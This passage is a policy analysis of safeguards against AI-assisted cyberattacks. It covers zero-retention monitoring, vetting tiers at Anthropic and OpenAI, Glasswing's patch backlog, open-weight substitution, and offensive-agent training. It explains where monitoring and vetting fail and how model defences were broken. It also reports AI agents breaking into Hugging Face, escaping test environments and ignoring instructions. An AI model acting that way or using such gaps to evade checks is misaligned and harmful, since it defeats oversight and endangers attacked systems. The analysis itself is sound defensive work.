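OpenAI takes a similar approach but gives itself more power to act. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Previously, OpenAI's checks for customers with zero data retention examined each interaction separately. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions, while the conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the conversations on its own servers,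 encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff can read conversations | No | No, unless the customer shares them |
| The customer receives | Alerts without prompts or answers | Full alerts |
| The developer receives | Not stated in Anthropic's announcement | The type of activity and its severity |

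OpenAI can use its limited signal to decide whether to act against an account, which matters most when the customer is the attacker. But it must decide without reading the conversations, and a penetration-testing company could easily produce the same signal as a criminal group. The customer can appeal and share the relevant records, so legitimate users bear part of the burden of proof.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the preview with Anthropic's 30-day rule, then still in force. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that nobody outside OpenAI could check the claim that its staff would never see the content, because the technical details were not public at the time. OpenAI has since added the system to its developer documentation, which requires customers to set up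 their own storage.

Separate storage may make it harder to link accounts. If an attacker uses keys stolen from ten companies, the evidence is split among ten separate stores, and each company may see only a small part of the campaign. Neither developer explains in its announcement whether its system can combine signals from different customers. A developer could try to match alerts by type and time, but these would provide far less information than the full sessions that Brown and colleagues' monitor compares.

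OpenAI announced another monitoring change in the same week, covering its own models' behaviour. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) describes classifiers that pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI designed the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes. A similar target for customers' misuse would be valuable, since an alert that fast would have arrived while the three-hour break-in described above was still under way.

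## Vetting users and restricting access

Vetting checks a user's identity and purpose, which gives a developer evidence that the text of a request can't provide. Users who pass get looser restrictions, known as trusted access. In April 2026, Anthropic let only about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview. By October, individual researchers could apply to use a newer Mythos model for defensive work. Early access has helped defenders find many flaws, but they find them much faster than anyone can repair them.

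### What a check on the person adds

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work because security skills can serve both attackers and defenders. A business registration or professional accreditation is much harder to produce than a typed claim of permission, so it better separates the two groups.

Vetting doesn't separate attackers from defenders perfectly. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are attackers. A moderate check approves 5% of attackers and 90% of defenders, and a strict one approves 1% of attackers and 60% of defenders.

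| Check | Attackers admitted | Defenders admitted | Defenders turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Moderate | 5 | 8,910 | 990 |
| Strict | 1 | 5,940 | 3,960 |

The strict check keeps out four more attackers than the moderate one but turns away 2,970 more defenders. That is a poor trade if the access only speeds up malware analysis, but perhaps a good one if the access would help an attacker shut down a power grid. Developers therefore divide access into tiers and check applicants for the riskier tiers more closely.

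An approved account is also far more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. OpenAI showed this by testing GPT-6 Astra with and without the looser limits for vetted defenders.

### From application to withdrawal

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), applicants first identify themselves. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number.

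The applicant then has to show that they work in security. A description of their work is enough for basic defensive access, but a team that wants to run simulated attacks needs stronger evidence. A company's in-house red team must show that the company has an established security programme, for instance through a recognised certificate or a bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also show that its testers are qualified, and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test beforehand. A testing firm can instead point to an accreditation or membership of a professional body. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

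Approved accounts are worth stealing, so both companies also set login rules. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and makes customers replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, even its lowest tier will require a phishing-resistant login method, one that a fake login page can't capture, and will no longer allow long-lived keys. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key, and disables password login and ordinary email recovery.

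Approval unlocks a limited range of tasks, often in only one part of the customer's account. At OpenAI, an administrator has to turn on the looser limits for particular projects or groups of staff. Someone who hijacks an approved company's customer-service software therefore doesn't get the looser limits granted to its security team.

In return, approved users accept closer monitoring. Anthropic stores their conversations, and by default its staff can review what the automated systems flag. However, customers already exempt from storage for the Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work, so some organisations get looser limits without having their conversations stored. OpenAI decides on data storage separately from approving users. Customers must set up Private Safety Processing for any project that uses its GPT-6 Cyber model with zero data retention.

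The developer can also withdraw access. Anthropic reserves the right to limit or end access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. In August 2026, OpenAI removed individual accounts from Daybreak Blue, its tier for defensive work, after finding that they were affected by a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited some of these users to apply again. In its notice, OpenAI didn't say how many accounts it had removed or whether any belonged to people who should have failed the check.

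### Two schemes that have grown more alike

The two companies began with opposite approaches. Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It offered the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million of free use (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was adding levels to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which users get more capable tools by passing stronger verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this attempt at wide availability with Anthropic's short list of organisations.

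In May, OpenAI's programme had three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the differences with a flaw that was already public. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a working demonstration of the flaw and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. With trusted access, the model wrote the demonstration but declined to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber did both. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable.

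The programme is now called Daybreak Access. Its two tiers, Blue and Red, date from August 10 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*, 2026). In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a small number of approved customers (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program on October 6, and Glasswing's members are moving to that program's highest tier.

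This is how the two schemes stand in early December 2026:

| Tier | Who qualifies | What it unblocks | What stays blocked | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development | Identity or business check, multi-factor login, short-lived keys |
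| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house red teams, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Attacks on critical infrastructure, the most severe techniques | Proof of skill and authorisation, company devices, background checks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Teams authorised to test systems such as power grids, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure | Activities banned in every tier | In-depth review together with the US government, centrally managed devices |
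| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Penetration testing, looser limits on Astra, cyber models | Identity or organisation check, physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, GPT-5.6 Cyber, looser limits on Astra | Work on systems without permission | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |
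| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red customers approved for this model | The same kinds of work with a newer cyber model | Work on systems without permission | Further approval, requests only from approved network addresses |

Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Neither company lets approved customers pass their access on to others. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs separate approval from Anthropic, and the clients usually receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

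The most important difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is now who gets their strongest models. All three of Anthropic's tiers include Mythos, so even an individual can use it for defensive work. OpenAI's Blue tier loosens the limits only on certain models. OpenAI had tested Astra with Daybreak Blue settings, but as of November 2026, Blue customers could use it only with the ordinary limits. OpenAI says it is working to change this. Anthropic, previously the more restrictive of the two companies, is now the more open one, at least for individual defenders.

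### The head start

Developers offer a model to defenders first to give them a head start, because they expect attackers to get similar abilities eventually. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed this approach in 2025 and called it "differential access". Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without measures against misuse. Until then, Glasswing's partners could fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find.

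OpenAI staged its releases similarly. In August it delayed Astra and gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Axios described as part of an effort to prepare companies for autonomous attacks. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet its Critical threshold and needed stronger mitigations before release.

A head start of length *H* protects users from a particular flaw only if

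*t*(find) + *t*(verify) + *t*(repair) + *t*(install) ≤ *H*

Each *t* is the time one step takes, and *t*(find) starts when defenders get the model. Suppose *H* is 30 weeks, verifying a flaw takes 4 weeks, repairing it takes 2, and users take 6 to install the update. Defenders then have 18 weeks to find the flaw. A better model shortens the first step, but the other three depend mostly on people. If maintainers have more reports than they can handle, waiting also lengthens those steps.

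It is unclear how long Glasswing's head start lasted. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, became public about seven months after the project began. But attackers may have had an opportunity much earlier. About two weeks after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview in AISI's attack tests and had defences that AISI broke in six hours. A head start therefore depends on how well other developers guard their models.

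### From findings to patches

Glasswing's initial partners reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026) gives Anthropic's total for April to July as over 129,000 flaws, 33,000 of them high-risk.

Checking candidate flaws takes much longer than finding them. For open-source software, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces each problem, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in six months the company found over 29,000 candidate flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take nearly two more years.

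Anthropic has recorded few open-source repairs, according to three counts. The first is from Anthropic's May update, quoted by skybrian. The second is from the company's public dashboard, quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The third is from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), in which the security company VulnCheck critically reviews Anthropic's ledger of findings.

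| Date | Flaws counted | Number | Recorded as fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | High or critical severity, reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| May 22, 2026 | All those disclosed to open-source projects | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| November 2, 2026 | Those made public in the ledger | 7,349 | 217 | 3% |

The shares are not directly comparable, since they cover different groups of flaws and maintainers had little time to deal with the newest. But VulnCheck found that the ledger gained 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2. More than 1,600 findings were duplicates, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending.

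The ledger probably understates the repairs. Anthropic updates it only occasionally, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to the company, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. A larger omission, which Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, is that the ledger leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco make to their own products. These partners have paid security staff, so they may well patch faster than volunteers do, but outsiders can't check.

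Anthropic's May update put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. This average can include only flaws that maintainers have already fixed, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. There is a good reason to withhold some details. Anthropic explains that, by convention, finders wait 90 days before they publish a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users can update first. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic has published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's description. Once the description is public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that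 Anthropic had the finding earlier. Until then, no one can tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

Anthropic has tried to address the shortage of reviewers with OSS Scanner, which offers free scans to open-source projects that sign up. According to VulnCheck, this moves the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had published 34 of the scanner's reports. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. This is only one project, but its maintainers rejected about three quarters of the reports they had assessed, whereas Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real.

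Models can also write patches, though they can't yet do it alone. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the access that vetted defenders get and had them repair six serious, complex flaws. The models seldom blocked every known way to exploit a flaw without also changing how the program behaved. They would presumably do better on simpler flaws, but a patch that passes the tests and leaves part of the flaw open may be worse than no patch, because maintainers will think the flaw is fixed.

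VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start would produce the same low figure, because nobody exploits a flaw that defenders repair before attackers learn of it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Defenders may also have less time to repair flaws, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit them.

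### Defenders who don't qualify

OpenAI and Anthropic reserve access for penetration testing and exploit development for organisations. A skilled independent tester can't normally apply for the access the job requires, though OpenAI has made a few exceptions. A small testing firm without a well-known accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. High demand has pushed Anthropic's review times past its two-week target.

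Glasswing also had very few places at first. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of that number. The expanded programme partly addresses this, since Defense Access has no default limit on users and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Lack of money and expertise is also an obstacle. Through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services, in the US and elsewhere.

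Access can also depend on an organisation's country. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons why an organisation might not get access, including its country's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand that access over. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they can exclude a foreign hospital's security team because of its government.

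Both schemes extend beyond the United States. The members who joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. In September, OpenAI opened Daybreak to Ukraine to help protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's computer emergency team had handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025 (Stan, *'Ukraine is already on the front line'*, 2026). These schemes help the allies and institutions a developer chooses to work with, but do little for a small company in a country the developer considers risky.

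### Stolen and shared access

A group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview in the month it launched. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating. Checks on customers would not have prevented this, because the group got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

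Stolen keys also threaten approved customers, and the rule that keys expire within seven days limits the damage. Under it, the criminal group that used one victim's key for about three weeks would have had to steal a new one at least twice. The rule would not have stopped the attackers who took over a victim's cloud systems in three hours. Physical security keys and network address restrictions are more useful against such a fast attack, because they can stop an outsider from using the account at all.

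Deliberate sharing is harder to prevent, since the person who shares the access has passed every check. Anthropic caps the number of users in its two higher tiers and counts every administrator towards the cap. If an organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until the number falls. This discourages a company from adding large numbers of staff, but the developer has to rely on monitoring account use to detect colleagues sharing one account.

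### Who decides, and what approval leaves open

Private companies decide who counts as a defender, and rejected applicants have little recourse. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals, and its support staff could not change or explain a result. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days. Both companies sell security products or work closely with firms that do, so a rejected competitor might reasonably question the reasons for its rejection.

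Anthropic partly answers this objection by accepting outside credentials. When it accepts an accreditation or a place on a public register, it relies on a judgement that somebody else made by known rules. For Specialized Access, it reviews new applicants together with the US government, which involves a public authority, but only one country's. The export controls of June 2026 showed that the same government could also cut off vetted partners overnight. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also vet applicants for several developers, so defenders would not have to prove the same facts to each one.

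Being admitted is also weak evidence that a customer controls its own staff and systems well. Anthropic can enforce some of its requirements directly. For example, a workspace in its developer console stays inactive until its key settings comply. For background checks, managed devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, Anthropic relies on the customer's attestation, a formal promise that a careless company can make as easily as a careful one.

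Approving a customer, even a careful one, doesn't show that a particular target belongs to it. A licensed penetration tester may have permission to attack one company's network but not another's, and the requests may look the same. OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users target and whether they have authorisation. A provider could gain that confidence by approving a list of systems along with the user and blocking work on anything else. This would suit a company that tests its own network but would be cumbersome for a testing firm whose targets change every week.

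## Open-weight models as a substitute for guarded ones

Attackers whom a developer turns away can download an open-weight model and run it without vetting, classifiers or monitoring. Guarding a closed model therefore denies attackers only the help they can't get elsewhere. In AISI's tests during 2026, the best open models roughly matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. With a gap that short, guarding a model mostly delays attackers' access to its abilities.

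### The substitution argument

Suppose that an attacker uses whichever available model works best. Let C be the attacker's success rate with a closed model that has no mitigations, G the rate with the same model once its developer guards it, and O the rate with the best unguarded alternative. Guarding the closed model then achieves

reduction in uplift = max(C, O) − max(G, O)

If mitigations make a closed model less useful to an attacker than an open-weight model, the attacker switches to the open-weight model. The mitigations then reduce the help the attacker gets only by the lead the closed model would have without them, and tightening them further gains nothing. Once the open-weight model closes that lead, the reduction is zero.

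In an invented example, attackers succeed 40% of the time with a new closed model that has no safeguards, 15% once its developer adds them, and 25% with the best open model. The success rate with the best open model then rises by 2.5 percentage points a month.

| Months after release | Best open model (O) | Closed model without mitigations (C) | Reduction from guarding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
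| 2 | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 4 | 35% | 40% | 5 points |
| 6 | 40% | 40% | 0 |

If attackers make 1,000 attempts a month, guarding the model prevents about 450 successful attacks in the six months before open models catch up. Without an open alternative, it would prevent 1,500 in that time.

Developers of closed models renew their lead over open models with each release. If every new closed model is well guarded and open models always match it six months later, attackers stay six months behind. The value of this delay depends on how much closed models improve in six months and on what defenders do with the time.

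The formula assumes that switching costs nothing, which isn't quite true. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, so most attackers would have to rent computers or use a hosting company. Some attackers also seem to prefer closed models. Several groups in Anthropic's September report stole keys to commercial services instead of downloading an open model, though they may only have wanted someone else to pay for the computing.

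The best alternative to a well-guarded model may also be a closed model with weak defences. AISI broke GPT-5.5's defences in six hours, at a time when GPT-5.5 was much more capable than any open-weight model.

### The official tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In between, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment. K3 scored 32% on the browser-exploit test ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 earned its score entirely through partial progress and never achieved full code execution.

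K3 came closer in The Last Ones, where it completed one of ten attempts. The two best closed models had completed six and seven in earlier tests. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average progress is more informative. K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, well short of the US models' 28.5 but ahead of the 11 averaged by GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3 was further behind than the step count suggests.

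The testers had switched off the US models' system-level defences, so they measured C and O but not G, the help an attacker could have got from the public versions. On ExploitBench in July, C exceeded O by 44 points, which is the most that guarding the US models could have withheld from attackers on that test. For full code execution, nearly all of the US models' ability was worth guarding, because K3 offered no substitute.

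K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations, so an attacker could use whatever ability the model had without needing to bypass them.

Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and found that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench. As of the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that benchmark, and closed models completed their first attacks in early 2026. K3 completed none of Irregular's hardest tests, which involve open-ended research on real targets.

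### The models that followed

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

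AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on Doing Life, a new range that simulates a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model ran without its defences, while Kimi ran as Moonshot offers it to customers. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. These differences are far too small to rank the two models, but the results make it unlikely that Kimi is much weaker at this kind of attack.

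Neither open-weight model completed Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved. The newest closed models therefore still have enough of a lead to justify safeguards on them.

The most recent detailed figures for DeepSeek's network-attack ability are for V4-Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model released seven months earlier. But DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash scored slightly higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's internal exploit test. Which open model leads therefore depends on the kind of attack.

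AISI estimates the lag by finding the closed model that each open model most resembles and comparing their release dates:

| Open model | Similar closed model | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Network attacks, newer ranges | About 5 months, counted to the release of the weights |

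These estimates are close to the lag of four to eight months that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives for open models' general abilities. By December 2026, AISI judged that the cyber gap had "broadly held" since July. The UK's NCSC expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027. Adding four to seven months to December 2026 gives April to July 2027, which fits that forecast.

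A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, so being a few months behind in July meant having no full browser exploits. If closed models jump again, guarding them will matter more even if the lag stays the same. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, and attackers who adapt a model to their purpose may do somewhat better.

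Price also affects substitution because a cheaper model allows more attempts. In July, a full-length run on a network range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, but not if every attempt ends at a step the model can't do. K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42 each. If its failed attempts cost the same, an attacker on Doing Life would spend about $140 per success.

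### Which mitigations survive release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the only mitigations left are those trained into the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed account of how well these hold up. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai.

Tse and colleagues rate data filtering as one of the most durable defences, though Moonshot's filtering removed only a small part of K3.1 Pro's skill at writing exploits. Unlearning is weaker, since further training on as few as ten examples has undone it. A developer could also put offensive skill in a removable module, like those of Roland and colleagues, and leave that module out of the published weights.

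In recent open models, refusal training has offered little protection even before anyone alters the weights. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques overcame GLM-5.3's defences 64–100% of the time but never worked against guarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but others have reported similar findings. An open model performed worst in Scale's September test, giving usable help with 44% of harmful prompts, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as far behind closed models on safety.

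Developers can publish a classifier alongside the weights. Anyone can remove it, but it still prevents accidental misuse and saves honest companies from building their own. Hidden marks in the weights can help investigators trace an altered copy to its source, though a determined user can remove them too. Licences only restrain people who choose to follow them. Kimi K3's licence lets users modify and redistribute the model, and it requires some hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

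Hosting companies are perhaps the best remaining place for controls, because few people own enough hardware to run the largest models. A company that rents out access to Kimi could screen requests and vet customers much as Anthropic does. But it would lose business to any competitor that didn't, and it can do nothing about attackers who use their own or stolen machines.

### What developers promise before release

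Moonshot plans to raise the openly available level of cyber capability step by step, which would give defenders time to adjust to each increase. Its rule is that its open models should not extend the absolute frontier of that capability.

K3.1 Pro appears to meet the first part, since closed models can still do things that it can't. But the frontier is a poor baseline for judging how dangerous a release is, because attackers can't freely use restricted models such as Mythos 5. On AISI's ranges, K3.1 Pro adds nothing to what Mythos 5 can do when running without defences. It may still add a good deal to the capabilities previously available to unvetted attackers, because AISI had found no other open model at that level.

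The second part depends on how large the steps are. K3.1 Pro came only three months after K3 and more than doubled its score on Moonshot's own exploit test. That would be a large step for a security team that needs weeks to install an update. The rule also lets Moonshot's ceiling rise whenever OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model.

The framework by Tse and colleagues is more demanding. It asks developers to weigh four things:

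- the settings in which people will run the model
- who might misuse it
- what abilities someone could get out of it
- how well society can withstand the harm

The risk is too high when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Under the framework, a given ability counts as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one, because the developer can't control an open model after release.

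Developers should therefore test the model after simulating an attacker's changes to it, since testing only the released version could miss much of what the weights make possible. They should also measure marginal risk by comparing the model with existing tools and closed models. As with Moonshot's rule, the framework's baseline needs to be chosen carefully, because not everyone has access to a closed model's full ability.

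The results place the model in one of three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green-zone model in full only if even maliciously altered copies would be acceptable. They restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, for example by giving vetted researchers access first. They suspend the release of a red-zone model and reassess it.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested it first, broader access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Fasano and colleagues described the model as released by September 29, about six weeks after the announcement, so the partners' head start was probably short. Staging also did not strengthen the model's defences, which testers later overcame easily. By the framework's reasoning, a developer should assume that attackers can use nearly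 all of such a model's ability.

The framework calls for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. This is sensible, because a society with well-maintained software can tolerate more capable models than one without. But an overall judgement also leaves a developer that wants to release a model a lot of room to decide that society is ready. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can also add up to a large one, even if each is acceptable on its own.

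### Help for defenders and permanent copies

Open models let defenders work without a developer's permission. A hospital can analyse malware on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and a tester rejected by both vetting schemes can still use GLM-5.3. No provider can withdraw a downloaded model, whereas the US government's order of June 2026 cut off even Anthropic's vetted partners. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) says GLM-5.3 could help companies that want a cheaper way to scan for flaws, and Z.ai launched a scanning service, OpenVuln, alongside the model. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release, agree that the model's abilities can help people secure their systems. Defenders should still supervise GLM-5.3 closely, because it repeatedly ignored instructions in some of Irregular's tests.

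The substitution argument also supports Bianco's case against strict limits on closed models, at least for tasks that an open model does equally well. Developers should therefore loosen their limits as open models catch up, which Anthropic already aims to do for flaw-finding. They could also stop blocking a task but keep monitoring it, since they can still catch attackers who use a closed model when an open one would do.

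Defenders can also switch to open models, so a block deprives them only of the guarded model's lead over open ones, plus the time and effort of switching. Switching may be harder for defenders than for attackers, because attackers can set up an open model weeks before they need it, while a security team often discovers during a break-in that its usual model won't help, as Hugging Face did in July.

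The strongest objection to open release is that developers can't recall weights once people have copied them. They also can't update those copies if researchers later find a dangerous ability or a better defence. Developers of closed models can still make such changes, as Anthropic did when it retrained Fable 5's classifier within weeks. When the evidence about a model is unclear, this favours waiting, because the developer can still publish the weights later, although a few months' delay hinders defenders somewhat.

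Copies of an open-weight model are permanent, but the model adds risk only until another developer would have released an equally capable one. If that would have happened three months later, the release gave attackers the capability three months early, and its marginal risk after that is zero. This weakens the case against a single release much more than the case against releasing ever stronger models, because each developer can argue that another would soon have released an equally capable model, while the capability of openly available models keeps rising.

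### Training agents to attack

If attackers will get capable models anyway, defenders may need to attack their own systems first. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a position paper from February 2026, makes this case from the economics of crime. Sophisticated attacks used to take months of expert work, so criminals saved them for valuable targets. An AI agent can try thousands of small targets at little extra cost, and most of its attempts can fail. If an attempt costs *c* and a success earns *v*, attacking pays whenever

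P(success) > *c* / *v*

If a successful attack earns $10,000, a human expert whose time costs $2,000 per target has to succeed more than once in five attempts to make a profit. An agent that costs $42 per target needs only one success in 238. Small organisations that were never worth an expert's time therefore become worth attacking.

The paper argues that mitigations on models can't prevent cyber misuse, because attackers can remove them from open-weight models and a model that reasons well about code can work out attacks absent from its training data. It proposes three measures for defenders. Researchers would build tests that cover whole attacks, and would train agents through practice in cyber ranges, where it is easy to check whether an exploit worked. Organisations would keep these agents inside isolated, audited ranges and use what they find to train separate agents that only detect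 and repair flaws. Only the defensive agents would leave the range.

Training special offensive agents, which is part of this proposal, is less urgent than it was in February. The paper reports a best score of 28.9% on CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known flaws. Mythos 5 has since scored 83.8%, so defenders with access to such models already have strong offensive agents.

The paper answers several objections. To the objection that criminals may not adopt agents that are unreliable and easy to notice, it replies that early phishing kits were also unreliable but still made money. The campaigns Anthropic has documented since 2025 largely settle this point. To the objection that AI progress might stall, the paper replies that planning on this is risky, and open models' gains during 2026 support that view. It concedes more to a third objection, that nobody can be sure only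 responsible researchers will use the agents. It suggests strict access controls because training a model to behave well may not be enough.

Containment has become a more serious objection since the paper appeared. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic and independent researchers have described other agents that escaped from test environments. An isolated range may fail in the same way, and agents trained to break into systems would be especially good at finding its weaknesses. This is a reason to build better ranges and to prove that they can contain agents before training stronger ones in them.

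Better attacking agents also do little about the shortage of people to check and repair flaws, which was already Project Glasswing's main bottleneck. The paper's defensive agents are meant to solve this by writing patches and tests, but current models still struggle to patch complex flaws correctly. Until they improve, an organisation with more known flaws than it can repair would gain more from patching than from another attacking agent.

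## How much the layers reduce uplift together

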